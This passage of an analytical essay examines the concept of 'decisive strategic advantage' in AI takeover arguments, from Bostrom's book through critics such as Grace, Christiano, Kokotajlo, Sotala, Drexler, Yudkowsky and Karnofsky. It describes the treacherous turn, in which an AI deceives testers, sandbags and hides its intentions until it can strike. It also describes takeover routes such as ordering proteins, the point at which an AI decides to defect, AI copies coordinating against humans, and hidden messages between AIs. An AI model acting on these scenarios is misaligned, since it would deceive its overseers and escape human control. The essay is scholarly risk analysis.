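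In one version, from Yudkowsky, the AI designs proteins, orders them from commercial laboratories, and tricks or pays somebody to mix them, as a first step towards molecular nanotechnology (p. 98). Bostrom noted that drones, automated laboratories and similar developments might help an AI gain control, and that advances in cybersecurity might make this harder. But he doubted that any of these trends would matter in the end. "A superintelligence's power resides in its brain, not its hands," he wrote, and one human accomplice would probably be enough to complete the secret preparations (p. 99).

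In context, Bostrom was claiming in this sentence that a superintelligence could start with almost no equipment. It might still have to defeat a rival that also started with almost none. He qualified the claim in an endnote, where he wrote that a superintelligence's advantage in research may depend on access to laboratory equipment, to the extent that clever design cannot replace experiments (p. 277).

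The sentence is more misleading about defences. Secret preparation works only if nobody capable of detecting it is looking. An AI might safely assume that human investigators would miss it, but not that another AI of similar ability would, if that AI monitored the same networks and screened the laboratories' orders. Bostrom allowed for this on the same page, where he concluded that a superintelligence would likely rearrange the Earth's resources to suit its goals, "at least in the absence of intellectual peers" and of effective safety measures that humans had arranged in advance (p. 99). The capability-only reading omits both conditions, the absence of rivals and the absence of defences.

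### Whether intelligence brings power at all

Bostrom opened chapter 6 by attributing humanity's dominance to a slightly expanded set of mental faculties, which let us build up knowledge and technology over generations. He found it plausible that anything much more intelligent than us would be "potentially extremely powerful" (p. 91). The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review *Superintelligence 8* quotes, objected that brains had grown much more before humans appeared, without bringing such power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a much simpler animal, but Davis asked whether it might instead be like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

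Davis's objection shows that the history of brains is weak evidence for a general law connecting intelligence with power, but not that a superintelligence would be weak. One commenter on Grace's summary replied that both kinds of gap could exist, and that mice have good reason to worry about humans even if elephants are harmless. According to another comment, general intelligence may not be what made humans powerful, since Bostrom's own explanation relied on passing on culture. If so, an AI's power might come mostly from storing and sharing knowledge well, which other AIs, or people with better tools, might also be able to do.

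The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio made a similar point, which Miles Brundage quoted in his review *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* (2015). Bengio thought that growing complexity might stall AI research, leaving us with computers that were as smart as humans but had quick access to far more knowledge. By then, individual people might have access to that kind of knowledge too. On his view, the AI's absolute gains would give it less of an advantage because the humans it was competing with would also have improved.

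### The argument for catastrophe

In chapter 8, Bostrom argued in three steps that an existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of creating machine superintelligence (pp. 115–116). He began by arguing that the first superintelligence might obtain a decisive strategic advantage, and could then form a singleton and shape the future of intelligent life from Earth. What happened next would depend on the superintelligence's goals.

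The second step is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. We therefore can't assume that a superintelligence would care about human welfare. Bostrom thought it would be technically much easier to build one that cared only about calculating the digits of pi.

The third step uses the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same means. An AI whose only goal was to compute more digits of pi could still use more matter and energy to build computers, and would have a reason to remove anyone who might switch it off. People are also made of useful atoms and depend on resources that the AI could use for something else. Bostrom concluded that humanity could easily become extinct.

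He hedged this argument. At the start of the chapter, he wrote that the first superintelligence "might well" get a decisive strategic advantage (p. 115), which is weaker than the "probably" of p. 95. He described what followed as the outlines of an argument with loose ends, including whether a project could prevent its AI from obtaining the advantage. He also acknowledged that it might seem incredible that wider society would not shut down a reckless project in time (p. 116).

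If the AI lacks a decisive strategic advantage, the other two steps give it a motive to take over but not the ability. Rivals also complicate the motive. At the end of chapter 7, Bostrom warned that the usual reasons for acquiring resources may need important qualifications when a superintelligence can't rule out that others exist. An AI that seized resources might provoke a stronger opponent, so it could do better by trading or keeping quiet.

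Bostrom cited chapter 6 as the place where he had argued for the first step (p. 115), but his main argument that one project might get far enough ahead is in chapter 5. In chapter 6 he mostly described what a superintelligence could do if it had no peers. He also wrote there that one project would be likely to gain the advantage after a fast or medium takeoff (p. 104), though he had been less confident about the medium case in chapter 5. A reader who followed his reference would therefore find few of his reasons for expecting a superintelligence to have no peers.

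### The treacherous turn

One might hope to prevent the catastrophe by testing an AI in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaves well. Bostrom replied that an unfriendly AI would have as much reason to behave well there as a friendly one, because it would want to be let out (pp. 116–117). A test distinguishes the two only if they would respond to it differently. By Bayes' rule, good behaviour multiplies the odds that the AI is friendly by

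P(behaves well, if friendly) / P(behaves well, if unfriendly).

If both probabilities are close to 1, so is the ratio, and passing the test leaves the odds almost unchanged.

An unfriendly AI might also under-report its progress and deliberately fail some of the harder tests. But Bostrom suggested that continuous monitoring might detect the thought when an AI first realises that it should hide its intentions, because it has not yet begun to hide them (pp. 282, 284).

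In what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates more as it gets smarter. When it becomes "sufficiently strong", it strikes without warning, forms a singleton and starts to remake the world according to its final values (p. 119). Bostrom imagined decades in which smarter cars had fewer crashes and smarter military robots killed fewer bystanders. People would conclude that smarter AI is safer, and would go on believing it when it stopped being true (pp. 117–118). In an endnote, he credited Yudkowsky with stressing a related point, that a control measure can seem to work in one setting and fail catastrophically when the setting changes (p. 282).

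Bostrom's definition doesn't specify whom the AI has to be stronger than. He gave two answers in the surrounding pages. On p. 117 the AI waits until "human opposition is ineffectual", and on p. 119 it waits until its sponsor "and everybody else" cannot resist. These are equivalent if only humans could resist. But an AI that is stronger than humanity and weaker than a rival AI meets the standard on p. 117 and fails the one on p. 119. It might defeat humanity if it attacked, but it could not form the singleton that is part of his definition.

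"Sufficiently strong" also suggests a fixed level that the AI reaches by growing. On the relative reading, an AI could become strong enough without growing if people dismantled their defences or switched off the systems monitoring it. It could also stop being strong enough if the defences improved before it acted.

### How far the book prepared the capability-only reading

When Bostrom discussed rivals directly, he treated decisive strategic advantage as relative to the power of other agents. In chapter 9 he wrote that legal and economic penalties cannot restrain an agent with such an advantage, but that a balance of power might stop a particular AI from taking over the world (pp. 131–132). In an example in chapter 11, neither of two superintelligent powers has the advantage at first, which implies that superintelligence alone is not enough. The leader might gain the advantage through a later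 breakthrough, since a few days would be a long time at the speed of machine research, but Bostrom added that faster diffusion of technology could cancel this effect (p. 177).

Bostrom was less careful when he had only humans in mind. In chapter 9 he wrote that people must control a system before it becomes superintelligent, because they cannot do so after it has obtained a decisive strategic advantage (p. 129). This reasoning works only if the system gains that advantage at about the same time as it becomes superintelligent. That might happen if the AI has no peers, but he did not repeat that condition.

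Readers interpreted the book differently. Brundage summarised chapter 5 as arguing that a single project might become "sufficiently advanced relative to others" to achieve its goals on a global scale. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map on a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology website, includes the premise that a seed superintelligence could take over all the Earth's resources, including people, because it has "the cognitive and physical means" to do so. The map cites chapter 6 for this premise, but the premise includes no condition about rivals or safety measures and no "probably".

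The premise in the map fairly summarises Bostrom's takeover scenario but leaves out its opening assumption. He stated that assumption clearly, but many of his most quotable sentences omit it, so a later writer could quote him accurately and still end up with the capability-only reading. He is partly responsible for this, though he gave little argument for the reading itself. Its defenders would have to show that rivals and defences could not make a difference. Bostrom came closest to showing this when he suggested that a superintelligent AI might be smarter than us in the way that we are smarter than a beetle or a worm (p. 93). If so, human resistance may well be hopeless, but the comparison gives no reason to discount a second superintelligence.

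## 2014 to 2023: critics and sympathisers take the concept apart

Whether someone has a decisive strategic advantage depends on who they are, whom they have to beat, and what they can do once they have won. Bostrom usually had in mind a single AI or project gaining complete domination over a world much like that of 2014. Between 2014 and 2023 several writers changed one of these assumptions, sometimes because they doubted that AI would be so dangerous and sometimes because they thought Bostrom had overlooked other dangers.

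### Copies with different owners

Grace pointed out in her 2014 notes that the copies of an AI program could together far outdo the rest of humanity without having a decisive strategic advantage. Different people might control different copies and use them for different purposes, so the copies would not act as one party, which she called a strategic unit. She thought this was the usual outcome when a technology develops. Engines, for example, do far more physical work than human muscles, but they have not given any one party control over everyone else, because they have millions of separate owners.

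Grace thus varied the number of agents the AI serves. Bostrom's comparison with the rest of civilisation combined is informative only if we know how many parties the AI's share is divided among. In one of Grace's examples, a company sells versions of its AI to many organisations, each adapted to its buyer's goals. In a sense the company's AI has taken over the world, but the copies are acting for much of society. She expected that whether to sell or hoard would usually be obvious to a successful project. Someone who invented writing alone should probably not have kept it secret to try to seize power, even though they could reasonably have thought it would speed up all further progress.

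States do not always act as single strategic units either. When a reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs, Grace replied that the country was already a large part of the world, and that any small group within it would have found domination much harder.

Grace's point about copies assumes that the owners stay in control. If the copies all want the same outcome, they may work together regardless of who bought them. Her argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that a company could take over the world by selling a very capable product, but less reason to doubt that the product itself could, since Bostrom's argument for catastrophe concerns AIs that no longer do what their owners want.

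### A small team against the world economy

In his dissent to Grace's summary, Christiano kept Bostrom's definition and asked how a small group could meet it. He argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least a country or a wartime coalition. A small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its technological advantage outweighs its small size. It will usually prefer to sell or lease the technology, which becomes more useful as it is deployed more widely. War makes selling riskier because a sale can strengthen an enemy, but Christiano expected allies to share technology until at most a handful of factions remained. He concluded that anyone who expects AI to produce a decisive strategic advantage has to explain why AI is an unusual technology.

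Christiano's estimate that a billion-dollar team would need a 10,000-fold gain in productivity was, if anything, too low. Such a gain would bring the team to $10 trillion, while the world's output in 2014 was nearly $80 trillion. Christiano acknowledged that the team would still have only a modest fraction of the total.

One reader suggested that an AI could steal what it did not produce. Christiano answered that this would work only if the AI were better at stealing than the rest of the world. He thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, which requires large investments in personnel and equipment. He expected that if a firm came to dominate the economy, others would confiscate its assets by force before it could rob them. He conceded that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the unprepared world of 2014, but said he would be surprised if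 the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

Christiano agreed that very fast and surprising change could produce the advantage, most realistically through an abrupt change in which resources matter. A company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might suddenly hold 90 per cent, because the ability to do AI research had gone from a small part of the world's wealth to most of it. The value of what the company owns would have to rise about 90,000-fold relative to everything else. If investors and governments saw the change coming, they would buy or build the same resources beforehand, so the change would have to be unexpected as well as fast. Christiano thought this was not too likely, and said that clearer communication could make it much less likely.

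### How long a lead has to be

In 2019, Kokotajlo replied to people who expected a gradual takeoff in which many projects stayed close together and coalitions formed to offset any front-runner's advantage. They often cited Christiano. Kokotajlo accepted the gradual takeoff but argued that one project could still get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). He later restated the argument, and withdrew an important part of it, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021).

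Kokotajlo imagined a takeoff that resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs ten to a hundred times faster. He thought that for much of history a thirty-year lead in technology was probably not enough to take over the world, but that it probably has been since the Industrial Revolution. If the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, it falls to three years at ten times the speed and to less than four months at a hundred times. Leads of this length are reasonably common today. He concluded that a project might gain a decisive strategic advantage if it could keep such a lead for a few years.

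He argued that nobody took over the world during the Industrial Revolution because ideas leaked. Spies and imitators had decades to steal them from an entire economy, whereas a single corporation might keep its ideas secret through an AI takeoff that lasted only months or years. The leader might also attract the best staff and the most investment, or lobby for regulations that slowed its competitors. But a project that refused to sell its innovations would forgo income, and might lose to one that sold them.

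He confused two measures of a lead, the number of ideas that the leader has and the follower lacks, and the time the follower will take to discover them. A leader with 300 secret ideas is three years ahead of a follower who discovers 100 a year. If everyone then starts to discover ideas ten times faster, the follower needs less than four months to find the same 300, and the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

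The speed-up shortens both the lead a project has and the lead it needs by the same factor. At ordinary speed, a project with a three-year lead has a tenth of the thirty years it needs. At ten times that speed, it has a lead of 0.3 years and needs three, which is still a tenth. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

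A project can avoid this problem if it produces much of the progress itself and keeps the results secret. Kokotajlo compared two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. If each accelerates with its own engine, they stay three seconds apart, like Bostrom's cyclists. If a strong wind provides 90 per cent of the acceleration for both, the distance between them grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks a lot. The wind represents discoveries that everyone can use. He guessed that a corporation doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a several-year takeoff would probably be far enough ahead.

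Kokotajlo told one reader that the argument now led to "something close to the opposite conclusion", because shrinking leads make a decisive advantage unlikely to the extent that many projects share in the takeoff. He still believed the claim in his title. Another reader suggested that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as research, which would make hoarding easier. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but was unsure whether it would be enough. He said only that a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier accelerations.

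The discussion also showed that Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed less than Kokotajlo had thought. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and doubted only that a smaller entity such as a corporation could do so. Kokotajlo answered that he was imagining a corporation taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks, rather than fighting the United States, and that AIs would probably have taken over the corporation first. The standard is still world domination, but in this scenario the corporation would need to outmanoeuvre the people who direct a superpower rather than outproduce it.

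### Cortés and Pizarro

Grace had suggested looking for people who gained a decisive strategic advantage on a scale smaller than the whole world, and a reader of her summary offered the Spanish conquests in the Americas. A few hundred men under Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztec empire, and Francisco Pizarro did much the same to the Incas, so the first success was apparently not just luck. Other readers objected that the Spaniards had brought diseases to which they were immune, and that many local rebels had joined them, wrongly expecting to do well afterwards.

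Kokotajlo replied some years later that an AI would have local help too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, in which the AI advised one faction or secretly manipulated events, and somehow ended up in charge. He developed the comparison in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, adding the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured important trading ports around the Indian Ocean at roughly the same time. He warned that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had been responding to a simplistic model of military takeover, in which nobody can take over the world without more power than everyone else combined. He added that reading history books since then had not changed his overall opinion.

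The objection about disease is partly a matter of definition. Bostrom's phrase "technological and other advantages" would cover immunity to smallpox, so the Spaniards may have had a decisive advantage over the Aztecs even if disease was the main reason they won. But in that case their success is poor evidence that a modest technological lead is enough. Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Afonso. This is a good but limited reply, because Afonso captured ports and did not conquer an empire.

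The local allies matter more, since by Kokotajlo's own account they made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army. The conquest therefore supports his main point, that a small party can end up in charge without being stronger than everyone else put together. But the outcome also depended heavily on the opponents, as the same few hundred Spaniards would have had far worse prospects against a united Mexico. If AI is similar, its advantage will depend partly on how divided people are and whether they realise what they are helping it to do. All three expeditions succeeded, so one would also need to know about failed attempts to estimate how often such attempts succeed.

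A reader of Kokotajlo's review suggested using economic power to set an upper limit on the advantage an AI would need. An AI with more than half of the world's output could probably conquer the world by direct military force, and cases like the conquistadors suggest that much less may be enough. The limit is doubtful, though, when the rest of the world has nuclear weapons.

### An advantage sufficient for catastrophe

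Kaj Sotala, a researcher who wrote about AI risk for the Foundational Research Institute, thought Bostrom's threshold was too high. An AI that destroyed human civilisation and was destroyed in the process would never have dominated the world, so it would not have had a decisive strategic advantage, but this would obviously be a catastrophe. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) therefore defined a major strategic advantage as one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He counted a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more.

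The lower bar means that less capable systems are also worth worrying about. An AI might be unremarkable at most tasks but still good enough at biological warfare, cyberattacks or manipulating people to cause a disaster. Sotala noted that previous work had focused on superintelligent AI, whereas these crucial capabilities could appear at any point between narrow systems and superintelligence. He also thought that enormous damage was possible without greater than human intelligence, since whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war.

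An AI needs less capability to gain a major advantage than a decisive one, but Sotala wrote that how good it must be at biological warfare to pose a major risk still depends on how well the world can defend itself. In the full chapter, which appeared in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (Sotala, 2024), he added that some defences might prevent a decisive advantage but not a major one. For example, a country might eventually defeat an AI, but only after an epidemic had killed millions.

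Sotala paid less attention to defences when he discussed superintelligence itself. He summarised the argument of Bostrom's book as two claims: an AI could become superintelligent, and superintelligence would enable it to take over the world. The second claim is the capability-only reading, which doesn't mention peers or safety measures. He also wrote that with a superintelligence "we can assume that the AGI may get basically omnipotent", where AGI means artificial general intelligence. He called this a simplifying assumption, and it may be sensible for people who want to prepare for the worst case. But it doesn't show that rivals would make no difference, and elsewhere in the same post he explained why they might.

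He asked when an AI would turn against people. The usual assumption was that it would wait until it could win. But suppose two AIs could each gain a decisive strategic advantage if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to act first. Either may therefore attack when its chances are poor, if it expects them to get worse.

Sotala illustrated the choice with a simplified model from Shulman. Let P be the probability that an attack succeeds, and let S, F and C be the values that the AI expects from success, failure and continued cooperation. It attacks if

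P × S + (1 − P) × F > C,

which, as long as the AI prefers success to failure, is the same as

P > (C − F)/(S − F).

Suppose that a successful attack is worth 100 to the AI, a failed one 0 and cooperation 60. The AI attacks only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If a rival AI is likely to take over soon, cooperation might be worth only 10, and an 11 per cent chance is then enough. The threshold falls because the AI expects less from peace, even though it is no more capable than before.

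This complicates Bostrom's claim that an AI would wait until it was "sufficiently strong". Sotala thought an AI might stop cooperating at any level of capability, from very low to very high. An AI with only a major strategic advantage might use threats to extort resources, or it might want only enough independence to survive a takeover by a stronger AI. In one of Sotala's scenarios, several weak AIs attack because each fears that another is stronger, and they do catastrophic damage before people contain them. More rivals make any particular AI less likely to dominate the world, but on this account they can make an attack more likely.

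The lower bar also weakens the concept. If the leaders of nuclear powers already meet it, many parties can have a major strategic advantage at once, and it is not much of an advantage over anyone. Having one also doesn't establish the permanent loss of human control that Bostrom's argument was about. Sotala connected the two through global turbulence, a period in which institutions are under strain and long-term planning is harder. A disaster that killed millions could leave people less able to prevent a second AI from doing something worse. This is plausible, but he didn't estimate how likely it is, and a disaster could also frighten governments into taking precautions.

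### A world that has prepared

In 2005, Bostrom had cited K. Eric Drexler's work on nanotechnology for the idea of a decisive lead. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) replaced the unsuspecting world of humans with one that already had many kinds of superintelligent AI and had used them to build defences. He concluded, "In a prepared world, mere superintelligence would not confer superpowers." He cited the page on which Bostrom had defined superpowers by comparison with others, so he was applying Bostrom's own standard to a stronger opponent.

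Drexler expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each performing a task such as translation, engineering design or the development of new services. Such a collection could become better at nearly everything, including AI research, without containing a single agent that pursues its own goals. If somebody did build such an agent, it would have to operate among many other systems of similar ability. Drexler thought that the world's total AI capacity would greatly exceed that of any one system. The same software can run many times, with different training and for different purposes, so the technology behind one powerful AI can also be used to build its competitors.

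The preparation would start with competitions between AIs that design attacks and AIs that design defences. The simulations could use physical assumptions that favour the attackers, while giving the defenders far more resources, to find out what it would take to block an attack with a wide margin of safety. People would then deploy the defences before anyone needed them, and monitor what untrustworthy actors could physically do so that they could set an upper limit on the threat and keep enough force ready to meet it. On Bostrom's hacking superpower, Drexler noted that practical operating systems with mathematically proven security already exist.

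If defences of this kind are possible, his argument refutes the claim that superintelligence would be sufficient in every world. Whether they are possible is a technical question, and his own example is limited. A proof about an operating system covers only the properties its designers specified, and an attacker may instead exploit the hardware or a person with a password. Some threats, such as engineered diseases, may also be much easier to create than to stop.

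Timing is another difficulty, because the defenders need trustworthy AI of roughly superintelligent ability before an untrustworthy AI of similar ability acts. Drexler expected the services to come first because they are the most direct way to automate AI research. But he acknowledged that rapidly accelerating progress driven by proprietary tools could open wide gaps between competing groups and concentrate strong capabilities in one leader. The other systems he was relying on might then be too far behind to help.

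Finally, an organisation running the defences might itself have a decisive strategic advantage if it could monitor every potential threat and stop it by force. Drexler wanted the security services to be impartial, and acknowledged that he had not answered the questions they raised about constitutional order. He argued against the main alternative, a single AI that takes control of the world and manages it according to human values. He thought that people would not agree on the values or trust the AI, and that powerful actors would probably strike first if they saw an attempt to take control coming. This last objection applies equally to anyone who tries to build a worldwide security system without those actors' consent.

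### Losing control without a winner

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (March 2019) described two ways AI could go wrong without a single winner. He said failure would probably not look like the familiar picture of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

The first of Christiano's two scenarios is slow. Machine learning is best at pursuing goals that people can measure, such as profits or reported crimes, but these measures differ from what people want. As AIs take over more of the economy and government, they get better at improving these measures, and human reasoning gradually loses its ability to steer society. The second scenario ends more suddenly. Training may produce systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well as long as doing so gains them influence. Once society can no longer manage without these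 systems, a war, natural disaster or other shock might cause many of them to fail at once, which Christiano called a correlated automation failure.

Sotala had described something similar a year earlier. Companies, governments and individuals hand one function after another to AIs because the AIs are good at the work, until the AIs make all the decisions. People know this is risky, but by then they have built too much around the AIs to go back. Sotala classified this gradual takeover as a case of several AIs with a major strategic advantage. Because people give their power away voluntarily, nobody has to defeat the rest of the world.

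A group of AIs might also gain a decisive strategic advantage together. In his chapter, Sotala cited the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, who argued that an AI would do better to trade with the rest of the economy than to improve itself alone. But fast-thinking AIs would gain more from trading with each other than with humans. Hall suggested that an economy of AIs could grow from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in a decade, doubling roughly every seven months. Sotala concluded that the group might then have the advantage even if no single AI did.

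Grace's point about strategic units applies here. Countries that trade with each other still go to war, and a prosperous community of AIs might be just as divided. The community has a decisive strategic advantage over humanity only if its members are willing to act together. Christiano's scenarios don't require such cooperation, since humans could lose control to systems that never agree on anything. But they do require humans to have become weak relative to the AIs as a whole, so his argument still depends on relative power, though not on a leader's power relative to its closest rival.

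In his review, Kokotajlo wrote that he now found a version of Christiano's sudden failure the most plausible catastrophe, and that he had come to think less about decisive strategic advantage. He preferred to ask about points of no return, after which people could no longer prevent a bad outcome, and which might come well before anyone could dominate the world. He regarded "correlated automation failure" as a euphemism for a group of powerful AIs deciding to join forces and replace the existing order, as in a coup or a revolution. One of his readers had taken the phrase to cover transport and electricity malfunctioning. On Kokotajlo's interpretation, the AIs become a strategic unit when they revolt, and Bostrom's concept applies to the coalition. It would not apply if the systems merely broke down together, because nobody would have the advantage.

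### A definition with a date attached

The EA Forum entry's definition requires as much as Bostrom's and still concerns one agent. But its phrase "a position of strategic superiority" suggests a comparison with other agents more strongly than Bostrom's "level" of advantages does, since an AI might seem able to reach a level regardless of how strong the others are.

Three users of the forum, Pivocajs, Leo and Pablo (2020), wrote the entry. Pablo created it on 23 December 2020 with little more than the definition. An edit he made in May 2021 is about the right length to have added the reading list, which includes Christiano's *What failure looks like* and Kokotajlo's post on soft takeoff. The note that the concept is relative to the agent's situation, with its example of the year 1000, almost certainly dates from 27 July 2023, when Pivocajs made one edit that matches its length and another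 that matches the words "for example". For more than two and a half years, then, the entry did not include this point.

The example keeps the technology fixed and changes the opponent. It does not mention rival AIs, but the same reasoning applies to them, because a world with several advanced AIs may differ from the world of 2014 as much as ours differs from that of the year 1000. The entry later suggests that the holder may also need to be safe from attack. This stricter standard would exclude two states that could each disarm the other by striking first.

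## 2022 to 2026: when high capability alone is said to be enough

In 2022, Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a numbered list of reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is a later edition of the list. The second point is a very plain statement of the capability-only reading. An AI with "sufficiently high cognitive powers" and a moderately good channel to the outside world "will not find it difficult to bootstrap to overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". This resembles Bostrom's remark that a superintelligence's power resides in its brain, but lacks his proviso about intellectual peers.

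The word "sufficiently" makes the claim hard to test because it doesn't specify how much capability is enough. If an AI tried to take over and failed, one could always answer that it had not been capable enough. Yudkowsky made the claim more specific by extending the protein-ordering plan that Bostrom had borrowed from him. In the extended plan, nanomachinery builds artificial bacteria that run on sunlight, copy themselves from elements in the air, spread around the world, hide in people's blood and strike on a timer.

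He called this a lower bound because a smarter AI might think of something better, but it is only a lower bound if it is achievable. Yudkowsky noted that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and that this objection became rarer after AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. That is a fair point against those critics, but designing a factory made of proteins would take much more than predicting the shape of one.

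Elsewhere in the list, rivals appear as other people who might build a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky expected that two years after the leading project became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to do so too. The leader would therefore have to use its AI for what he called a pivotal use, a single task large enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. His example, which he said he did not recommend, was to burn all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. A project that could do this against the owners' wishes would be close to having a decisive strategic advantage over them. His account of what a careful project must do, and how soon, therefore depends heavily on how quickly rivals catch up.

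They matter less to Yudkowsky's account of the AI's power over people, because his subject was the power to destroy the world. Six parties can hold this power at once, though they cannot all dominate the world, and each new holder adds to the danger instead of holding the others in check. But an AI that wanted the Earth's resources would still risk losing them to another AI. Yudkowsky answered this separately, with an argument about bargaining.

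### Several hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, that an attack by AIs could succeed "against the combined forces of the entire world". He summarised the superpowers Bostrom had described, then argued that AIs would not need them, because AIs no more intelligent than people could win if there were enough of them.

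His estimate of their number relies on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumed that developers would need 10^30 elementary calculations to train the first AI able to do any job that a person can do remotely, and that each copy would then need 10^14 calculations a second to run. The computers that trained the AI could therefore provide

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work,

or about 300 million years. Whoever trained it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Google, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more hardware and do research on how to run more copies on the same machines.

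These figures are rough. They assume that running each copy takes about a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. Changing only that assumption to the central figure would reduce the number of copies to about 30 million, though Karnofsky noted that using the central assumptions throughout would increase the number. The AIs would be a very large workforce in either case.

The estimate compares AIs with people, so it is weak evidence of any one project's lead over others. A second company that trained a similar AI six months later, with as much hardware, could also run several hundred million copies. This doesn't affect Karnofsky's conclusion, because he assumed that the AIs "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity". He made that assumption to postpone the question of why AIs would attack, but it also implies that they are all on the same side. Grace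 had thought this unusual for a technology with many owners.

Karnofsky answered the objection that many companies and governments with AIs would balance each other. If AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to work together, he wrote, "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." This is correct if they are willing. In a footnote he suggested that AIs could coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to each other, which explains how they might communicate but not why AIs with different owners and training would want the same thing. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* gives better evidence that AIs could communicate, since they can already send each other innocent-looking sequences of numbers that carry a hidden message, in one case a favourite animal.

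There is a little evidence about whether AIs would be willing to help one another. Goedecke, a commentator on AI, discusses the private reasoning of an AI agent that considered whether to help another. The agent noted that helping would not benefit its own task, then found a reason why it might be useful later. Goedecke concludes that current models do not cooperate by default or treat other copies' tasks as their own. One passage of reasoning is weak support for such a general claim. The passage also suggests that an AI with no loyalty to other AIs may still help them when it expects something in return.

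The appendix to the Cold Takes post makes a more relative argument, that the same AI could be more dangerous if fewer other AIs existed. Karnofsky considered a cautious world in which people run very few human-level AIs, and concluded that it might be more dangerous in many ways. If a single AI escaped, it could make many copies of itself and would face little competition for computers.

### An advantage "over humans"

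By 2025, the term was being used for an advantage over humans in particular. MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to AI as an extinction threat, predicts that artificial superintelligence will "very quickly accumulate a decisive strategic advantage over humans". This is a narrower comparison than Bostrom's definition, which would also require prevailing over other AIs. In MIRI's sense, two superintelligences could both have a decisive strategic advantage at the same time.

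In *The Problem*, MIRI argues that humans could threaten a superintelligence by later building a second one with different goals, so the existing one would probably eliminate all rivals if it had an easy way to do so. This is a reasonable argument about a rival that doesn't yet exist, but it does not cover two superintelligences that emerge a few days apart, which Bostrom had considered in chapter 11.

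MIRI also uses a demanding definition of superintelligence: AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". Bostrom defined it by cognitive performance, which left open whether it would bring military superiority. MIRI's definition almost immediately implies that a superintelligence could defeat us. It is harder to determine whether companies are about to build anything that meets the definition.

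Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, put the short form of the argument in the title of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its sixth chapter is called "We'd Lose". According to the book's online companion, *Resources for Chapter 6*, the chapter discusses how an AI could beat humanity in a fight and whether it would need a long time to gain "a decisive technological advantage" over humanity. The book also tells a story of an AI takeover, but *Resources for Part II* says the story is not a prediction, so it would be unfair to treat the story's particular opponents as part of the argument.

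Even critical reviewers disagreed about this step. The Argument considered it the book's strongest, accepting that it would be "game over" if someone built an AI that could do anything any human has ever done, could carry out long-term plans and did not specifically want us to live well. A review in Lawfare treated two questions as open, namely whether a misaligned AI, meaning one with the wrong goals, would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. The questions are connected because the opposition an AI meets depends partly on what people and other AIs have done by then.

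Calls for a treaty also use the short form. In a June 2026 essay for Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, asked governments to prohibit superintelligence, which he described as "able to overpower countries' national security institutions". He reported that the head of the US National Security Agency had confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. If his report is accurate, it is striking evidence about one model and one agency's defences in 2026, although defenders can use similar models to find and repair the same weaknesses.

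Miotti discusses rival companies and countries in his essay only as others who might build a superintelligence. He thought governments could still prevent this because the necessary chips come from a few firms and the data centres are visible from space. The builders' strength therefore matters to his plan early on, when states are stronger than they are. It matters much less afterwards because he wants no superintelligence to exist at all.

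Academic writers also describe the danger this way. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a conference paper that distinguishes several meanings of "AI alignment", summarises the fear of takeover as the fear that AIs will hide their goals until they can pursue them "without threat of human interference". This matches the treacherous turn on p. 117 of Bostrom's book, which considers only human opposition, rather than the version on p. 119, in which nobody can resist.

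These texts can't represent everyone who worries about AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical essay on the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, that the AI safety community has no standard argument and no single unifying text. Three of the main texts discussed here come from MIRI or its leaders. The texts show that influential writers use the short form, but they are weaker evidence of a general change of mind since 2014.

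### What the inference requires

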